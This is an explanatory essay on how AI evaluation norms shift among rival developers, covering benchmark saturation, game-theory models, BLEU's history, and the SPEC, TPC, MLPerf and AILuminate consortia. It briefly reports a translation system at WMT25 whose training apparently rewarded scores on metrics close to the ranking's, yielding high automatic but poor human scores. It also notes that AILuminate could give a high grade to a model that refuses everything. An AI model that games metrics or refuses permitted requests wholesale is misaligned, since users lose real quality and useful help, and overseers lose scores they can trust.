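# How evaluation norms change among competing AI developers

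## What an evaluation norm is and who can change it

When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a new large language model, its announcement usually includes a table comparing the model's test scores with those of rival models. An evaluation norm is a shared expectation about which tests developers report, how they score them, and what they disclose about how they ran them. Developers follow these norms mostly because other developers do, and because a score is of little use without others to compare it with. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, count benchmarks, the field's standard tests, among the most influential "coordination devices" in modern AI research, because a test that stays in use also determines what researchers regard as progress.

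Evaluation norms become outdated. Once models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, or the questions leak into training data, the scores are no longer informative. Replacing the test is difficult because many of those who could do so are competitors, and the first to switch may be at a disadvantage.

### One test of 100 questions

Suppose a university group writes 100 chemistry questions, each with a single right answer, and publishes them with a grading program. They have made a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a way of grading answers, used to compare models. The group also has to pick a scoring rule, the formula that turns right, wrong and missing answers into a score. They choose a rule that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one.

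Two developers run the test. Model A answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right. Model B gets 76 right and 4 wrong, and abstains on the other 20 by responding "I don't know". Under the group's rule, A wins 80 to 76. If the group had subtracted a point for each wrong answer, B would have won 72 to 60 with the same answers.

The score also depends on the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and settings the developer uses to run the model. Perhaps A's developer allowed a calculator and ten attempts per question, and A would have scored 71 without them. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that a prompt format unlike the one a model saw in training, or even a difference in spacing, can shift results a good deal. The developer announces 80, which is the headline score. A leaderboard, a public ranking of models usually run by someone other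 than the developers, might use its own harness and list A at 73.

A few years later the best model scores 95 and the fifth-best 92. For a score *s* (as a fraction) on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*s*(1−*s*)/*n*), which is roughly how much the score would vary with a different set of questions. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 2.2 points for the top model, 2.7 for the fifth, and 3.5 for the difference between them. The 3-point gap is well short of the 6.8 points needed for significance at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer reliably separates the best models.

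Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this reasoning into an index. They divide the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error to get *R*, then compute exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to that error. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or above, which they class as high or very high saturation. They replace the number of questions, *n*, with its square root to stop very large tests from dominating. The chemistry test would then count as having 10 questions and score 0.93, compared with 0.48 using all 100. They found that switching between *n* and its square root barely changed the order of the benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92) but left only 18 percent of them in the same one of five bands, so the order depends much less on this choice than the count of 29 does.

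Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If 30 of the chemistry questions were on a web page that a developer collected, a model that can solve 60 percent of such problems without having seen them may recall those 30 and solve 42 of the other 70, for a score of 72. This can happen without anyone cheating. Benchmark authors can defend against it with a held-out test set, which is a set of questions they keep from the public and from developers. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with private test data were about as saturated as public ones, but they compared only four private benchmarks with 56 public ones, which is thin evidence for such a general conclusion.

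Benchmarks are eventually retired, meaning that developers stop using them to compare leading models. Developers may do this with or without an announcement, and they may not all stop at the same time. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, a coding test it had once promoted, in February 2026, while Anthropic continued to publish a score on release day.

### Three kinds of norm

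Norms about which tests to report are looser than developers' similar-looking launch tables suggest. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed releases by six developers over the year to October 2026 and found that the 39 releases reporting at least one public coding benchmark used 26 different ones between them. Akhtar and colleagues, who covered a longer period and all subjects, found 190 benchmarks in 61 developer documents. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that leading developers share no single set of tests and that each publishes those that make its own model look good. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) offers a workable check for a norm. It took the headline tables of five recent releases and kept only the benchmarks that at least two of them cited.

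Evaluators do concentrate somewhat on certain benchmarks, and a simulation in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) suggests what determines how much. Simulated evaluators arrive one by one, tend to choose popular tests, move away from tests that models have overfitted, and occasionally publish a new one. When almost no new tests appear, all the evaluators end up using a single benchmark, however heavily the simulation penalises overfitting. The supply of new tests mattered more than dissatisfaction with old ones. The simulation is deliberately simple, so this is only a hypothesis about real developers.

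Scoring norms cover both the formula and the conditions of the run. A norm of penalizing wrong answers, if developers generally accepted it, would change how every test is scored. Scoring norms are easy to break without anyone noticing, because two developers can report scores under the same benchmark name but use different harnesses.

Disclosure norms concern what a developer tells readers about an evaluation run, and current practice is poor. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 50,461 published results and found that 96.5 percent lacked at least one item from a minimal list of what is needed to reproduce them. For 98.2 percent of the model and benchmark pairs in its collection, only one party had reported a result, so readers had no second figure to compare. The collection leans toward English-language tests and leading models, which should, if anything, be better documented than the rest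 of the field.

Disclosure can sometimes replace a change of scoring rule. If both chemistry developers published their counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, any reader could work out the score under either rule.

### Who holds which lever

Test authors write the questions and the official scoring rule, decide what to keep secret, and can correct or withdraw the test, but they cannot make anyone report scores on it. They are not always independent of developers. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, and agreed with its maker to keep the partnership quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model. The effects of keeping questions secret are uncertain. In Dave and colleagues' simulated market, hiding the questions and their weighting narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened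 it on a few.

Developers choose the tests, the harness and the number that goes into the announcement, so they have full control over their own headline score but none over a rival's. A leaderboard operator can apply one rule and one harness to every model it can access, without asking the developers, but its ranking matters only if people look at it. A ranking that people do look at can influence which capabilities developers invest in. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who divide investment among capabilities to win head-to-head comparisons. In the model, the weight a ranking gives to a capability, such as coding, multiplies the return on improving it. The paper's data from LM Arena, a public ranking, show developers improving faster in categories where they trail, while keeping some of their particular strengths.

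Journals and conferences can refuse papers that leave out required information. This penalizes a researcher who wants the publication, but not a company that only wants to post an announcement. Customers can ask for a particular score or run their own tests. Dave and colleagues note that most customers use scores as stand-ins for capabilities they cannot assess directly. They also assign a role to funders and the media, since money and coverage tend to follow high scores.

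Governments could define sufficient evaluation by law, but so far have chosen not to. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but El Filali and Bedar observe that the Act does not specify a benchmark or metric. The voluntary risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, likewise calls for documented tests without specifying what would be sufficient.

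### Two developers and a new scoring rule

Suppose both chemistry developers report scores under the old rule, and researchers propose the version that penalizes wrong answers. Each developer decides which rule to use. The payoffs below are illustrative numbers that stand for whatever the developers care about, such as sales or reputation. The row developer's payoff is listed first.

| Coordination version | Rival uses new rule | Rival uses old rule |
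|---|---|---|
| Uses new rule | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Uses old rule | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

A developer that switches alone gets 0 because nobody can compare its number with anything. Economists have studied the same problem in product standards. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that when many users already have the old technology and the transition is gradual, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the burden of incompatibility.

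The outcome is stable whenever both developers use the same rule. A developer drops from 3 to 2 if it alone goes back to the old rule, and from 2 to 0 if it alone switches to the new one. A developer that expects its rival to switch with probability *p* gets 3*p* on average from switching and 2 from staying, so it should switch once *p* exceeds two thirds. A credible common signal that raises both developers' expectations above that point is enough to move them to the new rule, and nobody has to enforce it afterwards. For example, one developer can publicly switch in a way it cannot reverse. The rival then gets 3 for following and 2 for staying, so it follows.

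Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that firms with identical preferences and complete information do not get trapped in an inferior standard, but that firms with incomplete information can. A developer unsure whether its rival prefers the new rule may decline to switch because it would risk a payoff of 0 if the rival didn't follow.

If buyers look at the headline scores and ignore the rules behind them, a developer reporting 80 under the old rule looks better than a rival reporting 72 under the new one. The payoff for keeping the old rule while the rival switches then becomes 4, and the other payoffs stay the same.

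| Dilemma version | Rival uses new rule | Rival uses old rule |
|---|---|---|
| Uses new rule | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Uses old rule | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each developer now does better by staying, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival switches, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival stays. Both therefore stay and get 2, though both would prefer to switch together and get 3. A common signal does not help, because even a developer certain that its rival will switch gains a point by staying. A developer that switches first ends up with 0, because its rival does best by staying and getting 4.

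*Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a French-English model suite, treats benchmark contamination as a game. Each developer chooses how much benchmark data to train on. Training on more helps a developer exceed the others' average, but it weakens the model's general ability and risks detection. Depending on how large these drawbacks are, the only equilibrium is either that all developers stay clean or that all contaminate to the same degree. In the second case, no developer is ahead of the average, and all have weaker models and risk detection. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) had earlier applied collective-action reasoning to the concern that AI companies would underinvest in safety.

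Two simplifications in the tables could mislead. One is that the tables show both developers moving from 2 to 3 without showing where the extra point comes from. If developers cared only about rank, they could not both gain. In the model of Raman and colleagues, for example, developers' win rates always add up to the same total, so a new scoring rule can redistribute wins but cannot create any. The extra point has to come from somewhere else, such as customers who trust the scores more or money no longer spent on chasing a bad target.

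The tables also treat the developers as equals. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) found that firms with strong reputations or large existing networks tend to oppose making products compatible, while weaker firms tend to favour it. By analogy, the developer that leads under the old rule has the most to lose from a new one. The paper also distinguishes a joint standard, which any participating firm can veto, from an "adapter", which one firm can build without the others' consent. An outsider who runs both chemistry models and publishes both scores has built something like an adapter.

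### Changing the payoffs

Suppose that using the old rule lowers a developer's payoff by *f*, whatever the rival does. If *f* is between 1 and 2, the dilemma becomes a coordination game, in which a signal can work. Staying with the old rule while the rival switches now yields less than the 3 from switching too, but switching alone is still worse than staying. If *f* is more than 2, switching is better whatever the rival does, and no signal is needed. *Earth stewardship* describes a similar change in environmental treaties, where the threat of trade restrictions against non-parties helped make the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer work.

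Buyers who read the new score impose such a penalty by discounting old-rule numbers, and they also raise what a lone switcher gets above 0. A leaderboard that applies the new rule removes much of the developer's choice, because the new score is public whatever the developer reports. A publication condition affects only those who want to publish. A law can make *f* as large as legislators like, provided somebody checks compliance.

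### Telling the games apart

Two developers that both use an old rule look the same whether they are in a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma. The difference shows after someone announces a new rule. If rivals adopt it without the threat of a sanction and keep to it without supervision, that suggests a coordination game. Slipping back to the old rule, or quietly choosing a test harness that favors their own models, suggests a prisoner's dilemma. *Coordination and Collaboration* (Stein, 1982) makes the same distinction for agreements between states: coordination is self-enforcing, whereas collaboration needs ways to monitor cheating and secure compliance.

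What happened to the holdouts also helps show which game the developers were playing. A developer that kept the old rule and gained attention or customers from its higher number was getting the payoff of 4 for defecting in the prisoners' dilemma. One that said it would move when others did, and then moved, was probably playing the coordination game. Such statements are easy to make, so the later behaviour should count for more. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, warned against treating the dilemma as the model for every problem of cooperation, and the warning applies to scoring rules too.

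A change in norms may also involve neither game. A developer may drop a test because it scores poorly on it, or because the test has saturated and reporting it brings no benefit. In either case, it would switch regardless of what its rivals did. Stein allows for this, noting that standardisation sometimes reflects interests that were in harmony all along. Showing that rivals held a developer back requires evidence that it preferred the new norm for some time but kept to the old one.

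## BLEU: the machine translation score that stayed in use for two decades

Machine translation researchers kept a scoring norm for years despite knowing its faults. *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed a formula for scoring translations without human judges. Critics had published serious counterexamples by 2006, but nearly every paper in the field still used the formula in 2020.

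### How BLEU scores a sentence

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) compares a system's output with one or more human translations, called references, by counting the word sequences they share. If the reference is "the committee will publish its final report on Monday" and a system writes "the committee will publish the report on Monday", the two share the sequences "the committee will publish" and "report on Monday".

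For each length from one to four words, BLEU calculates the share of word sequences in the system's translation that also appear in the reference translation. Under a rule called clipping, a sequence counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference. If the system writes "the" twice and the reference contains it once, only one counts as a match.

| Sequence length | Sequences in the output | Matches after clipping | Precision |
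|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 | 7 | 0.875 |
| 2 words | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 3 words | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 words | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |

The geometric mean of the four precisions, (7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4), is 0.5. Precision alone would favour a system that output only the few words most likely to match, so BLEU multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty. The penalty is 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1−*r*/*c*) when it is shorter, where *c* is the output length and *r* is the reference length. Here the output has 8 words and the reference has 9, so the penalty is 0.88 and the score is 0.44, which most papers would print as 44. In practice researchers add up the matches over a whole test set before taking the mean, because a single sentence often has no matching four-word sequence and would score 0.

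The formula doesn't take meaning into account. The scrambled output "report on Monday the committee will publish the" also scores 44, because it has the same number of matches at every length. "The committee will publish its final report on Tuesday" scores 86 despite getting the day wrong.

### Why it spread

Human evaluation requires people to read and rate every system's output, and to do it again whenever a system changes. BLEU needs a reference translation to be made only once. After that it costs almost nothing to run, so a developer can use it after every small adjustment. In early testing, BLEU also ranked five Chinese-to-English systems much as human judges did.

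BLEU then gained credibility from its use in official evaluations. NIST ran an annual translation evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, and used BLEU alongside human ratings. A 2006 workshop that later grew into the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) also used both to evaluate 14 teams from 11 institutions (Koehn and Monz, 2006, *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*).

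Developers also began to tune their systems to BLEU. Most of the fully automatic Arabic-to-English entries in NIST's 2005 evaluation used internal weights found by searching for the highest BLEU score. A team that tuned its system to another measure would probably have scored worse on BLEU, the measure its rivals reported.

### Disagreement with human judges

That 2005 evaluation also produced the best-known early counterexample. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn pointed out in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research* (2006) that human judges ranked one of the seven entries first, but it came sixth by BLEU. BLEU accounted for 14 percent of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning each system preserved when that entry was included, and 87 percent when it was left out.

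The entry was unusual because English speakers had chosen among machine-generated phrases and edited the result, so Callison-Burch and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They compared Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules, with a statistical system trained on so little data that its BLEU score was only slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and Systran did far better than its BLEU score implied. They recommended using BLEU to track changes to one system or to compare systems of similar design, but not to compare systems of different designs.

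In a much larger study at Microsoft, *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) collected 2.3 million human ratings of sentences from 4,380 systems and measured how often a metric and the human raters ranked the same system higher. Over 3,344 pairs of systems, BLEU agreed with the raters 74.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings, agreed 83.4 percent of the time.

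Some of those pairs were so close that the raters' preference may have been noise. In the 1,717 pairs with a statistically significant human preference, BLEU still gave the wrong system the higher score 203 times, about one in eight, compared with about one in 29 for COMET. The median BLEU gap in those 203 errors was 1.3 points, and researchers had long treated a gap of one or two points as reliable.

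Microsoft had used BLEU to filter models during development, so human raters saw only those that passed. On pairs of successive Microsoft models, BLEU agreed with the raters 99.4 percent of the time, more than any other metric. On comparisons with outside systems, which BLEU had not filtered, it agreed 90.7 percent of the time, while COMET stayed at about 98 percent on both. Kocmi and colleagues infer that Microsoft had discarded models its raters would have preferred. They call this indirect evidence, since nobody rated the discarded models and the pairs that passed the filter may have been easy for every metric.

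### Scores that only looked comparable

Two BLEU scores also often measured different things. Before counting word sequences, software has to split the text into tokens, and schemes for doing this differ on, for example, whether a hyphenated word is one token or several and whether capital letters matter. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the same system's output under several common schemes. The results typically differed by about one point, and by 1.8 for German to English, which is more than many papers claimed as an improvement. Post could not establish which scheme was used in four of seven well-cited papers, including the one that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

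Post, then at Amazon, wrote a free program called sacreBLEU to fix this. It downloads the standard test sets, does its own tokenisation so that users never handle the reference, and prints a line recording every setting. It also reproduces WMT's official scoring.

That compatibility explains how one person could start this change. A researcher who adopted sacreBLEU alone still had a BLEU score and could compare it with years of WMT results. In the two-developer game, the first developer to switch gave up almost nothing. Even so, the tool was far from universal two years later. *TensorBLEU* (2025) now describes sacreBLEU as the gold standard for published scores.

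### Why researchers kept BLEU

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, reviewed 769 papers from the field's main conferences between 2010 and 2020. BLEU scores appeared in 98.8 percent of them. In 74.3 percent, BLEU was the only evidence of quality, with no other metric or human evaluation, and that share was 82.1 percent for 2019 and 2020. Meanwhile, researchers had proposed at least 108 new metrics, nearly all with evidence that they agreed better with human judges. Of these metrics, 89 percent never appeared in a translation paper at those conferences, except in the papers that proposed them.

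BLEU stayed in use partly because of the coordination problem. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40 percent of papers compared their systems with scores copied from earlier papers. An author who used only a new metric would have had to rebuild the older systems for comparison. Reviewers added to the pressure. One at a 2017 conference was suspicious of a paper simply because it reported METEOR, a rival metric, and not BLEU.

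But this explains only why authors kept reporting BLEU, not why three quarters of them reported nothing else. Adding a second metric would have kept their results comparable and taken very little work, since sacreBLEU can also compute chrF, a metric that matches sequences of characters and agrees better with human judges. Marie and colleagues suggest that authors found BLEU differences easier to interpret. A second score could also undermine a good result. In WMT's 2020 Japanese-to-English task, one system led by 1.1 BLEU points, a margin most papers would have presented as a clear win, but another system ranked first on both chrF and human evaluation.

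The number of alternatives probably made BLEU harder to replace. Readers learn how much a one-point difference on a new metric means only if many papers use that metric, and with 108 candidates, no author had much reason to expect others to choose the same one.

A large company couldn't settle the matter either. Microsoft could change the metric its own engineers used, and its researchers could tell everyone else to stop using BLEU, as they did in 2021. But they could not supply COMET scores for other people's past systems or decide what reviewers would accept. Authors who switched first risked losing a basis for comparison, which suggests a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

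The best defence of BLEU is that same comparability. A new system's score on a WMT test set from 2014, computed with sacreBLEU, can be compared with the official results from that year. BLEU also works for any language, whereas COMET covered about 100 in 2021, and BLEU has no training data that might overlap with a translation system's. Agreeing on a single metric also offers some protection against cherry-picking. Kocmi and colleagues considered having research groups each commit to a different metric, but decided against recommending it because they feared people would pick whichever one confirmed their results.

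These are good reasons to report a BLEU score but weak reasons to rely on it alone. Many of the old scores were never comparable. Marie and colleagues raised one system's score from 36.6 to 39.5 just by processing the text differently before scoring. Researchers can preserve the record better by publishing their systems' translations of public test sets, which anyone can later score with any metric. The findings of both 2021 papers support this practice, and the Microsoft team explicitly recommended it.

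### How WMT moved

WMT had been comparing metrics with human judges every year since 2008. Its organisers collect translations from the systems that compete each year, then invite researchers to submit metrics and measure how well each one agrees with human ratings. In the results the Microsoft team gathered from these contests, BLEU did not beat chrF in any year. This annual evidence of BLEU's weakness was not enough by itself to change what authors reported.

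The contests depended on reliable human ratings, but by 2021 crowd workers' ratings were less reliable than the best automatic metrics. The organisers of the metrics contest therefore began collecting their own ratings with a method called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which professional translators mark each error and classify its severity. In Google's version, a major error usually carries a penalty of 5 points and a minor one 1 point.

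*Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the choice of human judge mattered. When crowd workers compared outputs with a reference translation, BLEU placed fourth among the metrics and MetricX, a large neural metric from Google, placed eleventh. When bilingual raters compared outputs with the source text, MetricX came first and BLEU second to last. The two groups covered different languages, but Freitag and colleagues think the crowd workers were mostly matching surface wording, as BLEU does. Sixty-three percent of the crowd ratings had failed quality control.

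BLEU finished last of 13 metrics that use a reference when judged against the translators' error annotations. The paper's subtitle begins "Stop Using BLEU". Its organisers had an interest in the result, because Google and Unbabel, the company behind COMET, paid for the annotations and their metrics took the first two places. That is a reason for caution about which neural metric was best, but it matters less for BLEU's position, because BLEU also ranked near the bottom when judged against the separate bilingual ratings.

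The call carried more weight than a single firm's advice because its signatories included employees of Google, Microsoft and Unbabel, which make competing metrics, and of public research institutes. They also named specific replacements. WMT could change its own ranking rule without outside agreement, as a leaderboard operator can, because it holds every competing system's translations. It has less influence over papers published elsewhere, which depend on reviewers and other conferences' reporting requirements.

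WMT based its official 2025 ranking on human evaluation. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) describe how annotators marked errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100, except for two language pairs that used MQM. WMT used automatic scores mainly to cut the field to about 18 systems per language pair. It made this selection without BLEU, using neural metrics and language models as judges, with a variant of chrF for Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had established that the neural metrics were reliable.

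The new metrics have already conflicted with human judgements. At WMT25, Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human annotators more often preferred Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached the top group in 14 of 16 pairs. For Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic result but a human score of 3.2, against 77.0 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the cause was its training, which rewarded high scores on metrics closely related to those in the ranking. Developers had once tuned their systems to BLEU in much the same way. The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that the automatic ranking might favour some techniques and that human evaluation would supersede it.

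The 2026 round, held in Budapest in October, continued to use human evaluation. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) cites its findings, subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". "Contrastive" presumably refers to having annotators judge several translations side by side, the approach that *Contrastive ESA* (2026) develops.

It is unclear how far ordinary papers have followed the call to stop using BLEU, because the count by Marie and colleagues ends two years before that call. But BLEU has not disappeared. *TensorBLEU*, published three years after the call, presents a faster way to compute it so that developers can use it while a model is still training.

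## SPEC and MLPerf: scoring rules written jointly by competing firms

Translation researchers had no shared body that could change what all of them reported. Computer makers created one in 1988, when they had a similar problem with speed figures. Four rivals founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), whose members still compete on tests they write together. MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware, has worked in much the same way since 2018. MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, has since tried to extend the approach to the safety of chat models.

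### How SPEC replaced incompatible speed figures

In the 1980s vendors often advertised speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), but some instructions do more work than others. Suppose one computer executes 20 million simple instructions per second and another executes 10 million complex ones. If a job takes 60 million simple instructions or 20 million complex ones, the first computer needs three seconds and the second needs two, although the first has twice the MIPS rating. Vendors also quoted results on small test programs such as Dhrystone and Whetstone. Dixit notes in *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* that tricks in the compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, could easily raise scores on these programs.

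Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS Computer Systems and Sun Microsystems founded SPEC in cooperation with the trade publication *E.E. Times*. Co-founder John Mashey recalls in SPEC's thirtieth-anniversary history that performance engineers were "so sick of being hassled with dumb benchmarks". Because the four companies started together, none of them had to be the first to publish a number that buyers couldn't compare with anything. SPEC had 22 member vendors by the time Dixit wrote, and 125 members in 22 countries by 2018.

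Each member had an interest in choosing programs that suited its own machines. Dixit, who worked at IBM, says members struggled over which workload would "show a particular system in the best light". Engineers from rival firms met at five-day "bench-a-thons" to make the same source code run on everyone's machines. Members voted on questions such as whether to publish a combined score, so no single vendor could block a change.

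SPEC's first suite, released in October 1989, contained ten programs, including a compiler and a circuit simulator. For each program, a vendor divided the running time on a VAX 780, an older reference computer, by the time on its own machine. A ratio of 20 meant that the vendor's machine was 20 times as fast. The overall score, called SPECmark89, was the geometric mean of the ten ratios. SPEC also required vendors to disclose the compiler version, operating system, machine configuration and any changes to the source code, so that others could check the result.

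### One program that distorted the score

The program matrix300 did little except matrix arithmetic. Some vendors used KAP, software that rewrote a program before compilation, to divide the matrices into blocks small enough to stay in the processor's fast memory. This made matrix300 run five to ten times faster. The textbook section *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks* cites a result 700 times as fast as the VAX and warns that users who expected such a speedup from their own programs would be disappointed.

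A geometric mean reduces the distortion from one such result but does not remove it. A machine with a ratio of 70 on every program has a SPECmark89 of 70. If blocking raises its matrix300 ratio to 700, the score becomes 70 × 10^(1/10), or about 88, even though the other nine programs run no faster. The separate floating-point score, which covered only six programs, rises to about 103. An ordinary average of those six would rise to 175.

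In January 1992, SPEC replaced the suite with two new ones, which had 20 programs in total and left out matrix300. One IBM system's floating-point score fell from 160.9 to 93.6, mainly because of that omission. Members also voted not to define a combined score for 1992, since integer and floating-point work were too different. But SPEC could not stop vendors from advertising more flattering numbers, and IBM's press releases still highlighted the system's old combined score of 100.3.

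Blocking was a real improvement that also helped other programs with large matrices. Mashey (1995), in *gcc as benchmark?*, distinguished such natural progress from compiler writers' "frenzied efforts" to crack a test. Both make a benchmark less useful, but only the second calls for a penalty. According to SPEC's page on the 1992 suite, SPEC later added baseline rules limiting the special compiler settings vendors could use.

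SPEC can also act against results it has already published. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that SPEC attached notes to more than 2,600 results for Intel processors, effectively invalidating them, after concluding that Intel's compiler contained an optimisation aimed at a specific test workload. The vendors' shared interest in a common test did not remove the incentive to exploit it. In the two-developer game, the vendors faced a coordination problem when agreeing on the test, but running it fairly was closer to a prisoner's dilemma, so the rules had to be enforced.

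### TPC-D and stored answers

Database vendors had a similar consortium, the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). In April 1995 it approved TPC-D, a benchmark that timed complex queries over large business databases. Vendors knew the queries in advance, so a database could compute the answers beforehand and look them up during the timed run.

In a November 1998 newsgroup exchange, Snorri Bergmann complained that Oracle's new 8i database had features for doing this. Bergmann also alleged that Oracle had earlier built a feature for another TPC test, and that people had discovered it by reading the required disclosure reports. In reply, Bucko (1998) expected new TPC specifications the following spring but was "not hopeful", because vendors made up the council. Oracle was one of 15 companies that TPC (1998) credited with work on version 2 of TPC-D.

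Bucko was too pessimistic. The council made TPC-D obsolete on 6 April 1999, less than five months later, and replaced it with two benchmarks that used the same database and the same formula. TPC-R represented reports a business runs repeatedly, where storing answers in advance is sensible. TPC-H represented questions users make up as they go, and ruled out precomputed answers. The council told readers not to compare scores from the two.

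Newsgroup posts are weak evidence of Oracle's motives, and stored answers do help a company that runs the same report every morning. The design of the two replacements is better evidence that precomputation had made TPC-D's scores hard to interpret. Splitting the benchmark in two also let vendors demonstrate precomputation without confusing buyers who needed something else.

### How MLPerf times AI training

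MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality target on a specified dataset, so a company can't get a faster time by settling for a worse model. Training times vary by chance, so submitters repeat each test, discard the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest. For runs of 10.0, 10.2, 10.3, 10.5 and 12.0 minutes, the result would be 10.3. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, this leaves an uncertainty of roughly 2.5 percent for image tests and 5 percent for others, so a 3 percent lead on a language test could be due to chance.

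MLPerf has two divisions. The closed division requires submitters to train an equivalent of the reference model in a prescribed way, so differences in training time reflect the hardware and the software that runs it. The open division lets them change the model or the training method, provided they reach the quality target. Before MLCommons publishes the results, submitters review one another's entries and can object to apparent violations. They are well suited to this because they know where engineers might cut corners and, as competitors, have a reason to check.

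Working groups that include employees of the submitting companies revise the tests between rounds. In November 2025, 20 organisations submitted to Training v5.1, which replaced a test based on BERT, a much older language model, with one based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) recorded 15 percent more submissions for the new test than for the one it replaced. In June 2026, MLCommons (2026) reported 24 submitters and 95 systems for v6.0, which added tests based on two mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-OSS 20B. Such models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. The November 2026 round, v6.1, included reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs.

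MLPerf needs frequent changes partly because hardware improves quickly. NVIDIA (2026) reported finishing one v6.0 test, which adapts an existing Llama 2 model to a task, in about 24 seconds on 512 chips. SPEC replaced its first suite partly because of short run times, since small timing errors matter more when a test takes only seconds.

### Agreed rules, selective entry

A company that accepts MLPerf's rules can still choose which tests to enter. NVIDIA reported that its platform was the only one with results on every test in the November 2026 round (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). Google submitted to the June training round but had not entered its own TPU chips in the two preceding rounds of MLPerf Inference, which measures how fast systems run trained models. AMD skipped the most advanced model in the April 2026 inference round and said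 it intended to submit later, as Kim reported in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*.

MLPerf still leaves room for selective reporting. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) reports that the April results were only partly comparable because NVIDIA, AMD and Intel entered different configurations, models and scenarios, and each publicised its own strengths. Buyers can trust that a published time follows the rules, but often cannot find a rival's time for the same test.

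NVIDIA's dominance may also discourage other companies from submitting results. After the April round, NVIDIA counted 291 wins for itself in training and inference since 2018, nine times as many as all other submitters combined. That count partly reflects how many tests each company entered. Still, a chipmaker that expects to lose has little reason to pay engineers to prepare a submission.

### AILuminate: a joint grade for safety

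MLCommons released AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chat models, in December 2024. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy violations and unqualified medical advice. The official test sends a model 12,000 hidden prompts, and other AI models judge whether each response breaks the published standard. Another 12,000 prompts are public for developers to practise on.

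Grades depend mostly on a reference system, which combines the results of two of the safest small open-weight models. The right-hand column below assumes this reference gives 120 violating responses to the 12,000 prompts.

| Grade | Rule | Violating responses in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1 percent of responses | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 12 to 59 |
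| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 60 to 180 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate | 181 to 360 |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | More than 360 |

A "Good" grade therefore means a model is about as safe as the reference, which may not be safe enough for a particular use. If small open models improve and MLCommons updates the reference, an unchanged model could drop a grade. A model could also get a high grade by refusing everything, because AILuminate does not score usefulness. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* acknowledges this possibility but calls such a model an outlier.

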